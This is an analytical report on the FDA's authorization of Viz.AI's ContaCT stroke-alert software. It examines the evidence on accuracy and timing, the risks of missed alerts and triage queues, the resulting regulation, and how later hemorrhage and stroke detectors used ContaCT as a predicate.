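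Whether 48 percent is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false alert. A specialist who gets two alerts and finds one real LVO has probably made good use of the extra few minutes. The FDA took this view, treating a false alert as a small disruption that does not affect the patient. But a busy network may scan thousands of patients a year, and specialists who often open false alerts may start to respond more slowly, which a test on stored scans cannot measure.

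### The timing comparison

To measure the time saved, Viz.AI needed to know how long specialists had waited for a call without the software.

A radiologist who finds an LVO usually phones or pages the specialist right away and notes the time of the call in the written report. Viz.AI found these notes in only 85 of the 300 reports. In 44 of the 85 cases, both ContaCT and the neuroradiologists had identified an LVO. For these 44 patients, the company measured the minutes from the completed scan to notification.

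| | Radiologist's call | ContaCT's alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 58.72 | 7.32 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 46.21 to 71.23 | 5.51 to 9.13 |
| Median | 51.50 | 5.60 |
| Standard deviation | 41.14 | 5.95 |

The mean difference was 51.40 minutes and the median was 44.78. ContaCT was faster in 42 of the 44 cases, by 6.1 to 206.4 minutes. The radiologist was faster in the other two, by up to 12.7 minutes. The patient with the 206.4-minute difference adds 4.7 minutes to the mean, so the median is a better guide to how much time a typical patient in this group might have gained.

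The company's press release mentioned "a 300-patient performance study" and then said that ContaCT gave faster notification "in over 95% of cases." That figure refers to 42 of 44 cases, though most readers would take it to mean more than 285 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for 42 of 44 runs from about 85 to 99 percent.

The FDA's confidence interval for the mean difference, 36.32 to 58.72 minutes, seems to contain an error. An interval for a mean normally extends equally far in both directions, but this one extends 15.08 minutes below the mean difference of 51.40 and only 7.32 above it. Some statistical methods can produce lopsided intervals, but the few very long delays in these data would tend to stretch the interval upward, not downward. The upper limit is also the same as the mean time for the radiologists' calls, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

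The published standard deviations allow a rough correction. If the two times are uncorrelated, the standard error of the mean difference is

√((41.14² + 5.95²) / 44) ≈ 6.27 minutes.

For 44 patients, the 95 percent interval extends about 2.02 standard errors, or 12.6 minutes, each way, so it runs from roughly 39 to 64 minutes. The two times came from the same patients and may be correlated, but this hardly matters because ContaCT's times varied so little. Even with the strongest possible correlation in either direction, the low end would be between 37 and 41 minutes. The mistake therefore does not change the conclusion that ContaCT was much faster in this group.

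### Who was left out of the 44

It is unclear whether these 44 patients were typical. With a sensitivity of 87.8 percent, ContaCT must have correctly flagged about 130 of the 300 scans, so about two thirds of its correct alerts had no recorded call to compare with. Radiologists may be more likely to record the time of a call when they made it promptly, which would make the usual delay look shorter than it was. They may also be more likely to record it in difficult cases that took longer, which would make the delay look longer.

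The FDA acknowledged that the mean difference "may involve some bias" for this reason. But it said that a difference of 51.40 minutes was large enough to "overwhelm any such bias," so the result would probably still be statistically significant if every correctly flagged patient had a recorded time.

A worst-case calculation supports the agency on this point. Suppose, unrealistically, that in all of the roughly 86 cases without a recorded time, the radiologist had called the specialist the moment the scan ended. ContaCT would then have been about 7.3 minutes slower in each of those cases. It would still have been about 13 minutes faster on average across all 130 patients, and the difference would probably still be significant. However, the FDA's argument addresses only whether there was a benefit, and it is consistent with a true average time saved well below 51 minutes.

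The 44 cases also exclude every LVO ContaCT missed, and those patients would gain no time. If the 51.40 minutes applied to all the LVOs the software caught, the average gain over all LVO patients would be about 45 minutes.

### Two different clocks

The FDA called ContaCT's time "directly analogous" to the radiologist's. Both were measured from the end of the scan, but the radiologist's time ended when a doctor who had looked at the images told the specialist that the patient had an LVO, while ContaCT's ended when the software sent a message. The specialist would still have to notice the message, open the images and decide whether the alert was right.

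Viz.AI also measured the software's time under test conditions, while the radiologists' times came from working hospitals. A radiologist may have had other urgent scans to read, or trouble reaching the specialist. ContaCT had neither problem in the test. In a hospital, its message could arrive while the specialist was asleep or operating, and the study's time to notification does not include the wait for a response. For such cases, the patent describes read receipts and the option of contacting someone else if a specialist does not respond within a minute or two.

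A fairer comparison would have timed both ContaCT and the radiologists in the same hospital during the same period, until the specialist had seen the images and accepted the finding. ContaCT would probably still have been faster, since its median time was under six minutes and the radiologists' was over 51. It is less likely that the difference would have stayed at 51 minutes.

The time saved also depends on how quickly a hospital's radiologists already work. In the evaluation on 650 CTAs, notification without the software took 32 minutes on average, and Viz LVO took an average of 5 minutes to process a scan. The software could therefore have saved about 27 minutes, roughly half of what Viz.AI found. The FDA pointed instead to a 2013 study by Sun and colleagues, in which more than 60 minutes passed between the first CT scan and notification of the specialized stroke center. The agency considered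 this similar to the 58.72 minutes in Viz.AI's data. But Sun and colleagues measured how long one hospital took to notify another, which can involve more steps than a call from a radiologist to a specialist.

### From minutes to days of healthy life

Viz.AI had no data on whether patients did better with ContaCT, so the argument for a health benefit relied on published research. The summary lists this research under the heading "Real World Evidence." The FDA said in its news release that it had used real-world evidence, together with a clinical study, to show that the software could notify a specialist sooner. That evidence consisted of old radiology reports and journal articles, and none of it came from hospitals using ContaCT.

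The articles included a pooled analysis of five randomized trials of thrombectomy and an analysis of how the benefit in one trial depended on the time until blood flow returned. In another of the articles, published in 2017, Atte Meretoja and colleagues estimated that every minute saved before treatment gives a patient an average of 4.2 extra days of healthy life.

This number came from a model, as NeurologyLive's *Endovascular Therapy* (2017) explains. The researchers combined the records of 2,474 stroke patients who had received clot-dissolving drugs in Helsinki between 1998 and 2014 with results from randomized trials and Finnish survival statistics. Of these patients, 729 would have been eligible for thrombectomy or a similar procedure. The researchers then calculated how long patients would live, and with how much disability, after different delays. The 95 percent prediction interval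 was 2.3 to 5.4 days per minute. Patients under 55 with a severe stroke gained more than a week per minute. Meretoja and colleagues cautioned that these were population averages and might not apply to hospitals with less experience than Helsinki's.

Viz.AI's study did not test whether each minute of earlier notice became a minute of earlier treatment. If it did, and if ContaCT saves 51.4 minutes and each minute is worth 4.2 days of healthy life, a patient would gain 216 days, or about seven months. The FDA did not publish this calculation.

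Suppose a scan ends at 2:00 at a hospital that cannot perform thrombectomy. ContaCT alerts the specialist at 2:07, while the radiologist would have called at 2:59. If the earlier alert lets the ambulance leave at 2:50 instead of 3:15, the patient gains 25 minutes, or 105 days by Meretoja's average. If no ambulance is available until 3:15, the patient gains nothing. At a hospital that performs thrombectomy itself, the gain could be close to the full 52 minutes between the alert and the call if the specialist calls in the team immediately, or it could be zero if the operating room is in use.

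Another study that the FDA cited, *Interhospital Transfer Before Thrombectomy Is Associated With Delayed Treatment and Worse Outcome* (Froehler, Saver and colleagues, 2017), shows how much time can pass after a specialist knows about a patient. Among the thrombectomy patients in its registry data, the median time from the start of the stroke to restored blood flow was 202 minutes for those who went directly to a hospital that could treat them and 311.5 minutes for those who had to transfer. Transferred patients who had not received a clot-dissolving drug left the first hospital a median of 75 minutes after imaging ended. An early alert can shorten that delay, but not the journey, which took another 35 minutes.

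Research since the authorization has strengthened the case that time matters. *Healthy Life-Year Costs of Treatment Speed From Arrival to Endovascular Thrombectomy* (Almekhlafi, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from seven randomized trials. Among 406 patients treated within four hours of when they were last known to be well, each 10-minute delay between hospital arrival and the start of the procedure was associated with a loss of 1.8 months of healthy life. That is about 5.5 days per minute, somewhat more than Meretoja's estimate. The researchers excluded patients transferred from another hospital, who are among those a direct alert to a distant specialist should help most.

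*Success with incrementally faster times to endovascular therapy (SWIFT-EVT)* combined five studies. In the first four and a half hours after a stroke, each hour saved before thrombectomy multiplied the odds of living independently 90 days later by 1.25 (confidence interval 1.16 to 1.35). If 40 out of 100 patients would otherwise have lived independently, saving an hour would raise the number to about 45.

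These estimates come from comparing patients who happened to be treated sooner with those treated later, since researchers could not ethically assign stroke patients to wait. Other factors, such as better care at faster hospitals, may explain some of the difference. Still, the estimates consistently favor earlier thrombectomy, which almost certainly helps.

The FDA concluded from the study only that specialists "may have the opportunity" to get involved substantially earlier, not that patients would be treated earlier. Robert Ochs, a senior FDA official for radiological health, went further in the news release, saying the software could benefit patients by notifying a specialist earlier, "thereby decreasing the time to treatment." Elsewhere in the decision summary, the agency noted that ContaCT only notifies the specialist, and that the regional health system is responsible for getting the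 patient and the specialist into the same operating room.

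## The February 2018 decision and the rules it created

On this evidence, the FDA granted Viz.AI's De Novo request. The agency saw "no major risks" in ContaCT because hospitals would keep reading every scan as before. In its decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, it considered what would happen to a patient after each of the software's four possible results.

### Four results

| Result | What the software does | What follows, according to the FDA |
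| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive | Alerts the specialist | The specialist gets involved sooner than usual |
| False negative | Sends nothing | The radiologist finds the LVO and calls the specialist as usual |
| False positive | Alerts the specialist | The specialist checks the images and dismisses the alert, losing a little time |
| True negative | Sends nothing | Care goes on as usual |

In each row, the FDA compared the patient with the same patient at a hospital without ContaCT. Suppose a radiologist's call would reach the specialist after *u* minutes and a ContaCT alert would after *a* minutes. With both in use, the specialist hears after min(*u*, *a*) minutes. If the software misses the LVO, no alert comes and the wait is *u*, the same as without ContaCT.

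The wait can never be longer than *u*, so on this reasoning the software cannot harm a patient with an LVO, however many LVOs it misses. Its sensitivity only determines how many of these patients benefit, and even a program that caught one LVO in ten would do some good.

This works only if installing the software leaves *u* unchanged. Two phrases in ContaCT's intended use are meant to ensure that. The software is "notification-only," so it gives doctors no marked clot, measurement or probability to rely on. It is also a "parallel workflow tool," meaning the radiologist receives the original scan and reads it without waiting for the software. The FDA explained in its news release that the alert goes out while the first doctor is still doing the standard review.

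Viz.AI did not conduct a reader study because ContaCT "doesn't have diagnostic outputs other than the notification." The FDA listed its 2012 guidance on 510(k) submissions for detection software, which covers tests of the software alone, among the documents behind its review. It did not list the companion guidance on tests with clinicians.

"Other than the notification" is a large exception, because an alert about a suspected LVO shows the specialist what the software found and in which patient. The specialist then opens the scan expecting a clot. A reader study could have measured whether that expectation leads specialists to accept false alerts. The FDA relied instead on the steps that follow, in which the specialist has to view the full images and talk to the treating doctor, and the radiologist reads the scan independently.

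### Five "minor" risks

In its formal benefit-risk determination, the FDA counted earlier notification as the benefit. A patient whose specialist hears sooner may still be eligible for clot removal or a clot-dissolving drug, which can save brain tissue. Against this it set five risks, all of which it called minor:

1. The software misses a positive scan, and the patient's care is wrong or late.
2. An alert about one patient delays the review of other patients' scans.
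3. A hospital uses the software on patients or images it was not designed for.
4. The software breaks down, and results are missing, late or wrong.
5. Doctors use the alert or the preview images to make a diagnosis.

The agency concluded that the benefit "significantly outweighs" the small amount of time specialists would spend on false alerts. For missed LVOs, it found "no risk compared to standard of care." That finding is hard to reconcile with the first risk on the agency's list, unless people work the same way with the software as they would without it.

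The FDA's decision summary and its 2020 classification order both pair each of the five risks with the same two remedies, "certain" design testing and "certain" labeling information. Neither document shows which test or warning is supposed to address which risk.

### Silence as reassurance

A radiologist or emergency doctor who knows the software checks every stroke scan may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the arteries are open.

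Doctors who take the absence of an alert to mean there is no LVO would usually be right. In a hospital where one scan in ten shows an LVO, ContaCT would send no alert for about 818 of every 1,000 scans if it performed as it did in Viz.AI's study. Only 12 of those 818 would show an LVO, so the chance of an LVO falls from 10 percent to about 1.5 percent when there is no alert. But doctors also get no alert when the software has rejected the scan or its server is down. The chance is then still about 10 percent, and a doctor waiting for an alert can't tell whether the software has analyzed the scan.

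Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call this kind of reliance "AI omission trust" and distinguish it from automation bias toward a visible recommendation. Hospitals can reduce that bias by having doctors commit to an opinion before they see the software's output. When the software sends no alert, doctors have no obvious point at which to do this. If a patient comes to harm, the record shows that a doctor overlooked something, but not the software's part in it. Karraz and Shahin also expect the problem to grow as doctors trust a system more. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not measure any of these effects.

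The closest measurement comes from mammography. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without the tool to 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less intently, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

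The readers coped much better with false marks. When the tool flagged something harmless, their specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. The FDA's assessment of ContaCT reached the opposite conclusion, that false positives did a little harm and false negatives did none. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) advised radiologists not to treat the absence of a prompt as a negative result.

An effect this large is unlikely with ContaCT. The mammography readers saw the tool's output as they read, whereas ContaCT sends the radiologist nothing. The mammography study was a small pilot, and its tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set (35 percent), while ContaCT missed 12 percent of LVOs. A blocked large artery is also usually easier to see than a subtle breast cancer.

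Evidence from brain scans is more favorable to the FDA. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study at several centers, reports that software for detecting bleeding in the brain missed 45 hemorrhages, about 4 percent of the total, and that radiologists found all 45. The FDA expected usual care to work this way. However, the result does not show how soon the radiologists found the bleeding.

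*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used an FDA-cleared hemorrhage detector. Only four (6 percent), none of them neuroradiologists, agreed that they tended to scrutinize a scan less thoroughly after the software labeled it negative. However, people are poor judges of their own attention, and the mammography readers could hardly have noticed a change of 0.03 fixations per second.

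Based on figures from Viz.AI's study, ContaCT saves an average of about 45 minutes per LVO patient, including the 12.2 percent of patients it misses. By a rough calculation, the lack of an alert would have to make each missed patient wait an extra 370 minutes, more than six hours, to cancel that benefit. If the software saved only 10 minutes for each patient it detected, an extra 72 minutes would be enough.

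So the software probably helps LVO patients as a group, even if some are delayed when it sends no alert. But the delayed patients are different from those treated sooner, and a patient whose LVO nobody notices may lose the chance of treatment altogether. The FDA's conclusion that there was no risk was therefore too strong, but it reasonably concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

To guard against this problem, the agency relies on the radiologist's full reading, backed by a label warning doctors not to use ContaCT "in-lieu of full patient evaluation." It is uncertain how well doctors absorb such warnings. AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review* reports that the FDA later advised that health care providers "may not be fully aware" that LVO software is only for triage.

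### Other patients in the queue

ContaCT works on a copy of the scan and does not change the radiologist's reading list. It could still delay other patients indirectly, for instance if a specialist who gets an alert asks the radiologist to read that scan first.

The risk is greater with software that moves flagged scans to the top of the list, which the new category also allows. FDA researchers have studied this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The simplest model in Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, has one radiologist who takes an average of 10 minutes per scan. If scans arrive at 80 percent of the rate the radiologist can handle, the average wait is

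10 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 40 minutes.

If the radiologist uses software with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 89 percent, and one scan in ten shows the disease, the software flags about 19 percent of scans. The radiologist interrupts other work to read them. By the model's formulas, flagged scans wait about 2 minutes and the others about 49. The average over all scans is still 40 minutes, because changing the order does not make the radiologist faster.

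Patients with the disease gain about 36 minutes on average in this example. (Thompson and colleagues put the gain at about an hour, which seems too high because the average wait without the software is 40 minutes.) But a diseased patient whom the software misses waits 9 minutes longer than without it, because a false negative from this kind of product moves the patient to the back of the queue.

Patients with other urgent conditions can lose time too. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, extended the model to several diseases and programs. They used the average accuracy of 12 FDA-authorized LVO products and assumed 30 minutes to read a scan.

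In one simulation, LVO patients shared a reading list with patients who had a subdural hemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull, and the software checked only for LVOs. At moderately heavy traffic, the time saved for LVO patients peaked when the software raised false alarms on about 20 percent of scans without an LVO. At that point, the hemorrhage patients waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the software. With more false alarms, their delay grew to about 50 minutes, while LVO patients saved less time.

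Adding a second program for subdural hemorrhage solved the problem for those patients. But when the researchers also included patients with subarachnoid hemorrhage, a different kind of bleed that neither program targeted, these patients waited significantly longer. A company that studied only the diseases its software targets would have missed this delay.

The FDA had listed the risk of such delays in 2018, but Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had quantified them. Their results come from a model with a single radiologist, a setup they chose to show the largest likely effects. They had no hospital data to confirm the results.

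*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered reading lists cut turnaround times by 43.7 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for software that only displayed a notification. ContaCT's alert differs from those notifications because it brings in a second doctor. Still, for software aimed at the radiologist, reordering the list is more effective but fits the FDA's 2018 argument less well.

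### Diagnosis on a phone

According to ContaCT's label, the preview on the phone is "for informational purposes only," and decisions about care have to wait for the workstation.

The app still gives specialists much of what they need to look for a clot. They can change how many slices it merges into one view, which makes an artery easier to follow. A specialist at home at 2 a.m. who sees an obvious blockage may well send for the ambulance before getting to a workstation.

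Acting on the preview would be outside the label, but it might help the patient. The FDA's case for ContaCT depends on specialists acting sooner, and getting to a workstation uses up some of the time the alert saved. The agency did not estimate how long that takes. Its summary describes no feature that would stop a specialist from acting on the preview, so the protection consists of the label and the specialist's judgment.

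That judgment may suffer when the software is wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

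These readers had to choose between several categories of suspicion, a judgment that is easier to influence than whether an artery is open. In Chen's study, false marks did not have this effect. Stroke specialists who review an alert on a workstation, with the radiologist's report on the way, are also better protected than a lone reader in an experiment. A specialist who decides from the phone has less of that protection.

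### False alerts, breakdowns and the wrong patients

The FDA's claim that a false alert takes only a little of a specialist's time is true of one alert but less clearly true of hundreds. The review *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* reports false notifications in up to 20 to 30 percent of cases in routine use. It also describes the risk of alert fatigue, in which doctors become less responsive to alerts in general.

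In the hemorrhage survey, only 12 of the 65 radiologists said false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable. Twenty-two, including 12 of the 23 neuroradiologists, agreed that the extra time spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits. The hemorrhage tool displayed its findings to radiologists as they read scans, whereas ContaCT's false alerts would create extra work for stroke specialists. A busy specialist could come to feel the same way.

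Alert fatigue reduces the software's benefit but does not refute the FDA's argument. If a specialist ignores a correct alert, the patient waits for the radiologist's call, as before.

Similarly, if the server fails, usual care continues, and the main danger is that someone takes the lack of an alert to mean the software found nothing. Viz.AI analyzed the hazards separately for each part of the system, including the server software and the phone app. Late results are a real problem with this kind of software. Seven comments in the hemorrhage survey were complaints that the output sometimes arrived late or was unavailable.

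ContaCT rejects poor-quality scans to prevent use on the wrong images, and its label lists the recommended scan settings. The label also restricts it to patients older than 22 who are being assessed for a stroke. The FDA's summary mentions no automatic check of age or the reason for the scan, so hospitals may have to enforce those limits themselves.

### From an order to a regulation

The FDA granted the request on February 13, 2018, 137 days after receiving it, and issued a corrected version of the order on January 13, 2020. It added the new category to the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080 on January 22, 2020, the same day it published its order on mammography and other detection software. The classification had applied since February 2018, so competitors did not have to wait two years to use it.

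The FDA's code for the ContaCT decision, DENG, means that it granted a De Novo request, but some databases get the outcome wrong. *DEN170073*, a page in an online device database, lists ContaCT as "Not Cleared" and says the FDA found it "lacked sufficient predicate equivalence," while its heading calls the same decision an "FDA 510(k) Clearance." Both descriptions are wrong because ContaCT was never in a 510(k) review.

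The regulation starts with an identification, which defines the products that belong in the category. They are prescription devices that analyze medical images and notify "a designated list of clinicians" that a time-sensitive scan is available. Nothing in the definition mentions strokes, brains or CT, so it can also cover, for example, an alert about a collapsed lung on an X-ray. Three limits turn the FDA's argument about ContaCT into conditions for everyone else:

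- The device does not mark or highlight a location in the original image. A program that circles the clot is doing the work of detection software, and its maker would have to show how it affects readers.
- The device does not remove cases from a reading queue. This rules out software that sets aside normal scans so that no doctor reads them, but not software that changes the order.
- Usual care has to continue alongside the device and stay the default for every patient.

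### What a maker has to show

The special controls consist of five requirements for testing and documentation and six for labeling. The table compares them with the FDA's public summary of ContaCT.

| Requirement | What Viz.AI supplied | Missing from the public summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the algorithms, their effect on care and their limits | An outline of each processing step | The workflow diagram and some details of the training scans |
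| Test protocols and data, specified in advance | 300 scans from two US sites, with accuracy goals | The goals |
| Results that demonstrate effective triage, with enough cases from important subgroups | Notification times for 44 patients | Any subgroup results |
| Standalone performance test | Sensitivity and specificity | The exact numbers of misses and false alarms |
| Software documentation | Hazard analyses, specifications and test records | The documents themselves |
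| Label: patient population | Patients over 22 with a stroke assessment and a CTA of the head and neck | Nothing obvious |
| Label: users and their training | Stroke specialists whom the hospital has authorized | What the training covers |
| Label: limitations, including when the device may fail | Warnings against use for diagnosis | Examples of LVOs the software is likely to miss |
| Label: compatible equipment and scan settings | Recommended and excluded settings | The recommended settings |
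| Label: operating instructions | A user manual | The manual |
| Label: summary of the tests, including subgroup results | Protocol, results and ROC curve, in the manual's appendices | Whether the appendices break down the results |

The FDA found that ContaCT met all of these controls, which is unsurprising because it wrote them while reviewing ContaCT. The finding is surprising only for the subgroup requirement, which seems to call for more than Viz.AI's small study could provide.

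The software documentation also depended on the parallel-workflow argument. Viz.AI prepared the documentation for a "moderate" level of concern under the FDA's 2005 software guidance. The FDA reserved the "major" level, which required more documentation, for software whose failure could lead to death or serious injury, even indirectly through delayed information. A late LVO diagnosis can do that, so the moderate level makes sense only if usual care catches what the software misses.

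### Effective triage

The central requirement is that testing must demonstrate "effective triage." The regulation gives one example, "improved time to review of prioritized images for pre-specified clinicians," and otherwise requires "an appropriate measure to estimate the clinical effectiveness." A maker does not have to show that patients get treatment sooner or recover better.

ContaCT's evidence did not quite match the example, because Viz.AI timed the notification, not the specialist's review. The control's wording allows other measures, and the FDA accepted this one. The FDA also listed its reasoning about the four possible results under the same control, so part of the case for effective triage was an argument about how hospitals work, not a measurement.

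There is a good reason not to demand proof of better recovery. Research on treatment times suggests that saving an hour might raise the share of patients who live independently from 40 to 45 percent. A randomized trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The trial would need more than 3,000 LVO patients in all if the alert saved an hour, and still more if it saved less. Patients elsewhere would have to do without the software in the meantime.

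Measuring the time until a specialist opens the images, or until treatment starts, would take far fewer patients. It would also capture ignored alerts and slow responses, which a standalone test leaves out. But makers can only measure these times in hospitals that are using the software, and none of the special controls requires makers to collect data there, before or after the sale.

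## How later devices used the stroke software as a predicate, 2018 to 2026

The Israeli company Aidoc filed a 510(k) on March 12, 2018, 27 days after the FDA authorized ContaCT, and named ContaCT as the predicate. Aidoc's product, BriefCase, looks for bleeding inside the skull, called intracranial hemorrhage (ICH). The FDA cleared BriefCase on August 1, 2018, according to Innolitics's record.

BriefCase reads CT scans taken without contrast dye and alerts a radiologist at a desktop computer instead of a stroke specialist on a phone. In its submission, Aidoc said BriefCase's indications for use differed "slightly" from ContaCT's.

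The change of recipient matters because the FDA's 2018 reasoning relied on the radiologist carrying on as usual. BriefCase prompts the radiologist to read the flagged scan sooner, so another patient's scan may have to wait. Aidoc responded that its software removes no scan from the queue and that usual care remains the default. That satisfies the regulation, but it does not show that the other patients are no worse off.

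Aidoc also measured time differently. For 59 patients with a hemorrhage, it compared the average time until BriefCase sent an alert (4.46 minutes) with the average time until a radiologist opened the scan in ordinary practice (72.58 minutes). The mean difference was 68.11 minutes and the median 37.42. Aidoc noted that a patient would gain this time only if the radiologist acted on the alert immediately.

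### Viz ICH and the equivalence test

Viz.AI also used the new category for its own hemorrhage detector, Viz ICH. The FDA received the submission on December 30, 2019, and cleared the device 79 days later, on March 18, 2020, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2020). The company named ContaCT as the primary predicate and BriefCase as a second one.

The comparison below comes from the 510(k) summaries on Innolitics. Device makers write these summaries, so the arguments for equivalence are the companies' own, whereas the FDA published its own account of the ContaCT decision.

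| | ContaCT | BriefCase | Viz ICH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | LVO | ICH | ICH |
| Input | CTA of the head | Head CT without contrast dye | Head CT without contrast dye |
| Output | Alert and preview on a specialist's phone | Alert and preview on a radiologist's desktop | Alert and preview on a specialist's phone |
| Marks the finding | No | No | No |
| Test scans | 300 | 198 | 261 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 87.8% (81.2–92.5) | 93.6% (86.6–97.6) | 93% (87–97) |
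| Specificity (95% interval) | 89.6% (83.7–93.9) | 92.3% (85.4–96.6) | 90% (84–94) |
| Mean time to notification | 7.32 minutes | 4.46 minutes | 0.49 minutes |
| Mean time in usual care | 58.72 minutes, to a call | 72.58 minutes, to opening the scan | 38.2 minutes, to notification |

Both predicates were legally on the market, so Viz.AI's argument began with intended use. The company described all three products as tools that notify a doctor about a time-sensitive scan. On that view, an LVO and a hemorrhage are two indications within one intended use, and the company called the differences between them minor.

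One could reasonably argue that the new indication raised a new safety issue, which would put it outside ContaCT's intended use. Doctors have to rule out bleeding before giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, because the drug can make a hemorrhage much worse. A doctor who took the absence of an alert to mean there was no bleeding could therefore give the drug and harm the patient, whereas a missed LVO mainly delays treatment. To guard against this, Viz.AI relied on the label and the radiologist's own reading, as it had with ContaCT.

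Viz ICH shares much of its technology with ContaCT, including the software that forwards scans, the server functions and the phone app. Its algorithm is different because it looks for hemorrhages on CT without contrast, a different target and scan type from ContaCT's. For the algorithm, Viz.AI cited BriefCase, which had already used one to find hemorrhages on the same type of scan.

Using two predicates this way did not count as a split predicate, because BriefCase was itself a triage product that the FDA had cleared by comparison with ContaCT.

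The company then had to show that the differences raised no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Aidoc had already described the question as whether the software detects findings accurately enough for a doctor to base a triage decision on them. Almost any alert program raises that question, whatever the organ or disease. Once the FDA accepts a question this general, the comparison with the predicate excludes very few devices, and the decision depends mostly on the test data.

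Viz.AI tested the algorithm on scans from two US hospitals, Erlanger and Mt. Sinai, using neuroradiologists' readings as the correct answers. The goal was for the low end of the confidence interval to exceed 80 percent for both sensitivity and specificity, and the algorithm met it on both measures.

Unlike the public summary for ContaCT, this one breaks the results down by hospital, age, sex, slice thickness, and the type and size of the bleed. Sensitivity was 98 percent for bleeding within the brain tissue but only 60 percent for subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the surface of the brain). The confidence interval for the 60 percent figure is 26 to 88 percent, which is consistent with 6 detections in 10 cases. For bleeds of 1 milliliter or less, sensitivity was 73 percent.

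The FDA thus cleared a hemorrhage detector that may miss a large share of one dangerous kind of hemorrhage. The 80 percent goal applied to the average over all types, and ten cases are too few to show how serious the weakness is. But a hospital can read about the weakness before buying the software, whereas it could not read ContaCT's results by clot location. The label also covers only scans from GE machines, so a hospital with a mix of scanners would get alerts for only some of its patients.

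The time comparison is harder to interpret. Usual care took 38.2 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 84.3 minutes, so a few very long waits must have raised the mean. The summary gives neither the median nor the number of patients. Viz.AI did not use ContaCT's 7.32 minutes as a benchmark and had no need to, since Viz ICH took about 30 seconds.

Having a predicate did not always make the review faster. ContaCT's De Novo request took 137 days, while BriefCase took 142 and HALO, a rival stroke product, took 233. These are calendar days and can include time the FDA spent waiting for a company's answers. The main advantage of a predicate is that the company does not have to make the De Novo arguments about class, benefits and risks.

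### Rival stroke products and the 7.32 minutes

According to the summaries on Innolitics and the FDA's site, companies with their own LVO detectors used several different benchmarks for alert time, rather than all using ContaCT's.

| Product | Cleared | Predicate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Time | Goal for time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid LVO | July 2020 | Rapid ICH | 97.0% | 95.6% | 2.86 minutes | Under 3.5 minutes |
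| HALO | November 2020 | ContaCT | 91.1% | 87.0% | 4.52 minutes (median) | No number given |
| StrokeSENS LVO | October 2021 | ContaCT | 89.4% | 87.4% | 0.75 minutes (processing only) | Under 5 minutes |

HALO, from the Dutch company NICo-Lab, comes closest to a direct comparison with ContaCT. In its summary on Innolitics, the company called HALO's accuracy and notification time "equivalent" to ContaCT's but did not quote ContaCT's figures. Quoting them would have helped its case, because HALO's slowest alert for a detected LVO took 7 minutes 12 seconds, slightly less than ContaCT's average.

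iSchemaView, which sells its stroke software under the RapidAI brand, did not compare Rapid LVO with ContaCT at all. Its predicate was Rapid ICH, the company's own hemorrhage detector. The goal of 3.5 minutes was supposedly "established by the predicate," but the Rapid ICH summary on Innolitics reports a time of 2.28 minutes and mentions no such goal.

Circle Neurovascular Imaging, the maker of StrokeSENS LVO, set a five-minute limit for processing, according to the device's summary on Innolitics. Processing time excludes transferring the scan and delivering the message, so StrokeSENS LVO's 0.75 minutes is not comparable to ContaCT's 7.32 minutes.

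More importantly, the summaries for Rapid LVO, HALO and StrokeSENS LVO give only the software's own time, whereas Viz.AI had compared ContaCT with ordinary care and Aidoc had done the same for its own software. A time of 2.86 minutes shows "effective triage" only if specialists would otherwise have waited much longer, and the evidence for that came from earlier products and studies.

This is a reasonable inference for LVOs. If an alert after seven minutes beats a radiologist's call after 50, an alert after three minutes should too. Asking each new company to collect old call times from radiology reports would add little, especially given how incomplete those records were in Viz.AI's study. The inference is weaker when the software looks for a different disease or alerts someone else.

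### A floor of 80 percent

Aidoc, Viz.AI, iSchemaView and Circle all aimed for more than 80 percent sensitivity and specificity. ContaCT's undisclosed goals were probably the same. Both of its confidence intervals had lower bounds just above 80 percent, and Aidoc used that goal in a submission it filed a month after the ContaCT decision.

The share of diseased cases a program must detect to pass depends on the size of the test. With 100 diseased cases, it has to detect about 88 percent for the low end of the confidence interval to exceed 80 percent. With 400, it has to detect only about 84 percent. A larger test lets a company pass with a less accurate product, but it also gives buyers a more precise estimate of that accuracy.

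The regulation contains no such number, and the FDA has cleared software that fell below it. One stroke program listed by Innolitics looks for LVOs on CT scans taken without contrast dye, where they are much harder to see. Its sensitivity was 76.4 percent, with a confidence interval from 67.3 to 83.9. In the maker's comparison with doctors, the software detected 73.6 percent of the LVOs, while experts detected 50.0 percent and other readers 37.7 percent. A detector with these results could still be useful to a hospital that cannot perform a CTA quickly.

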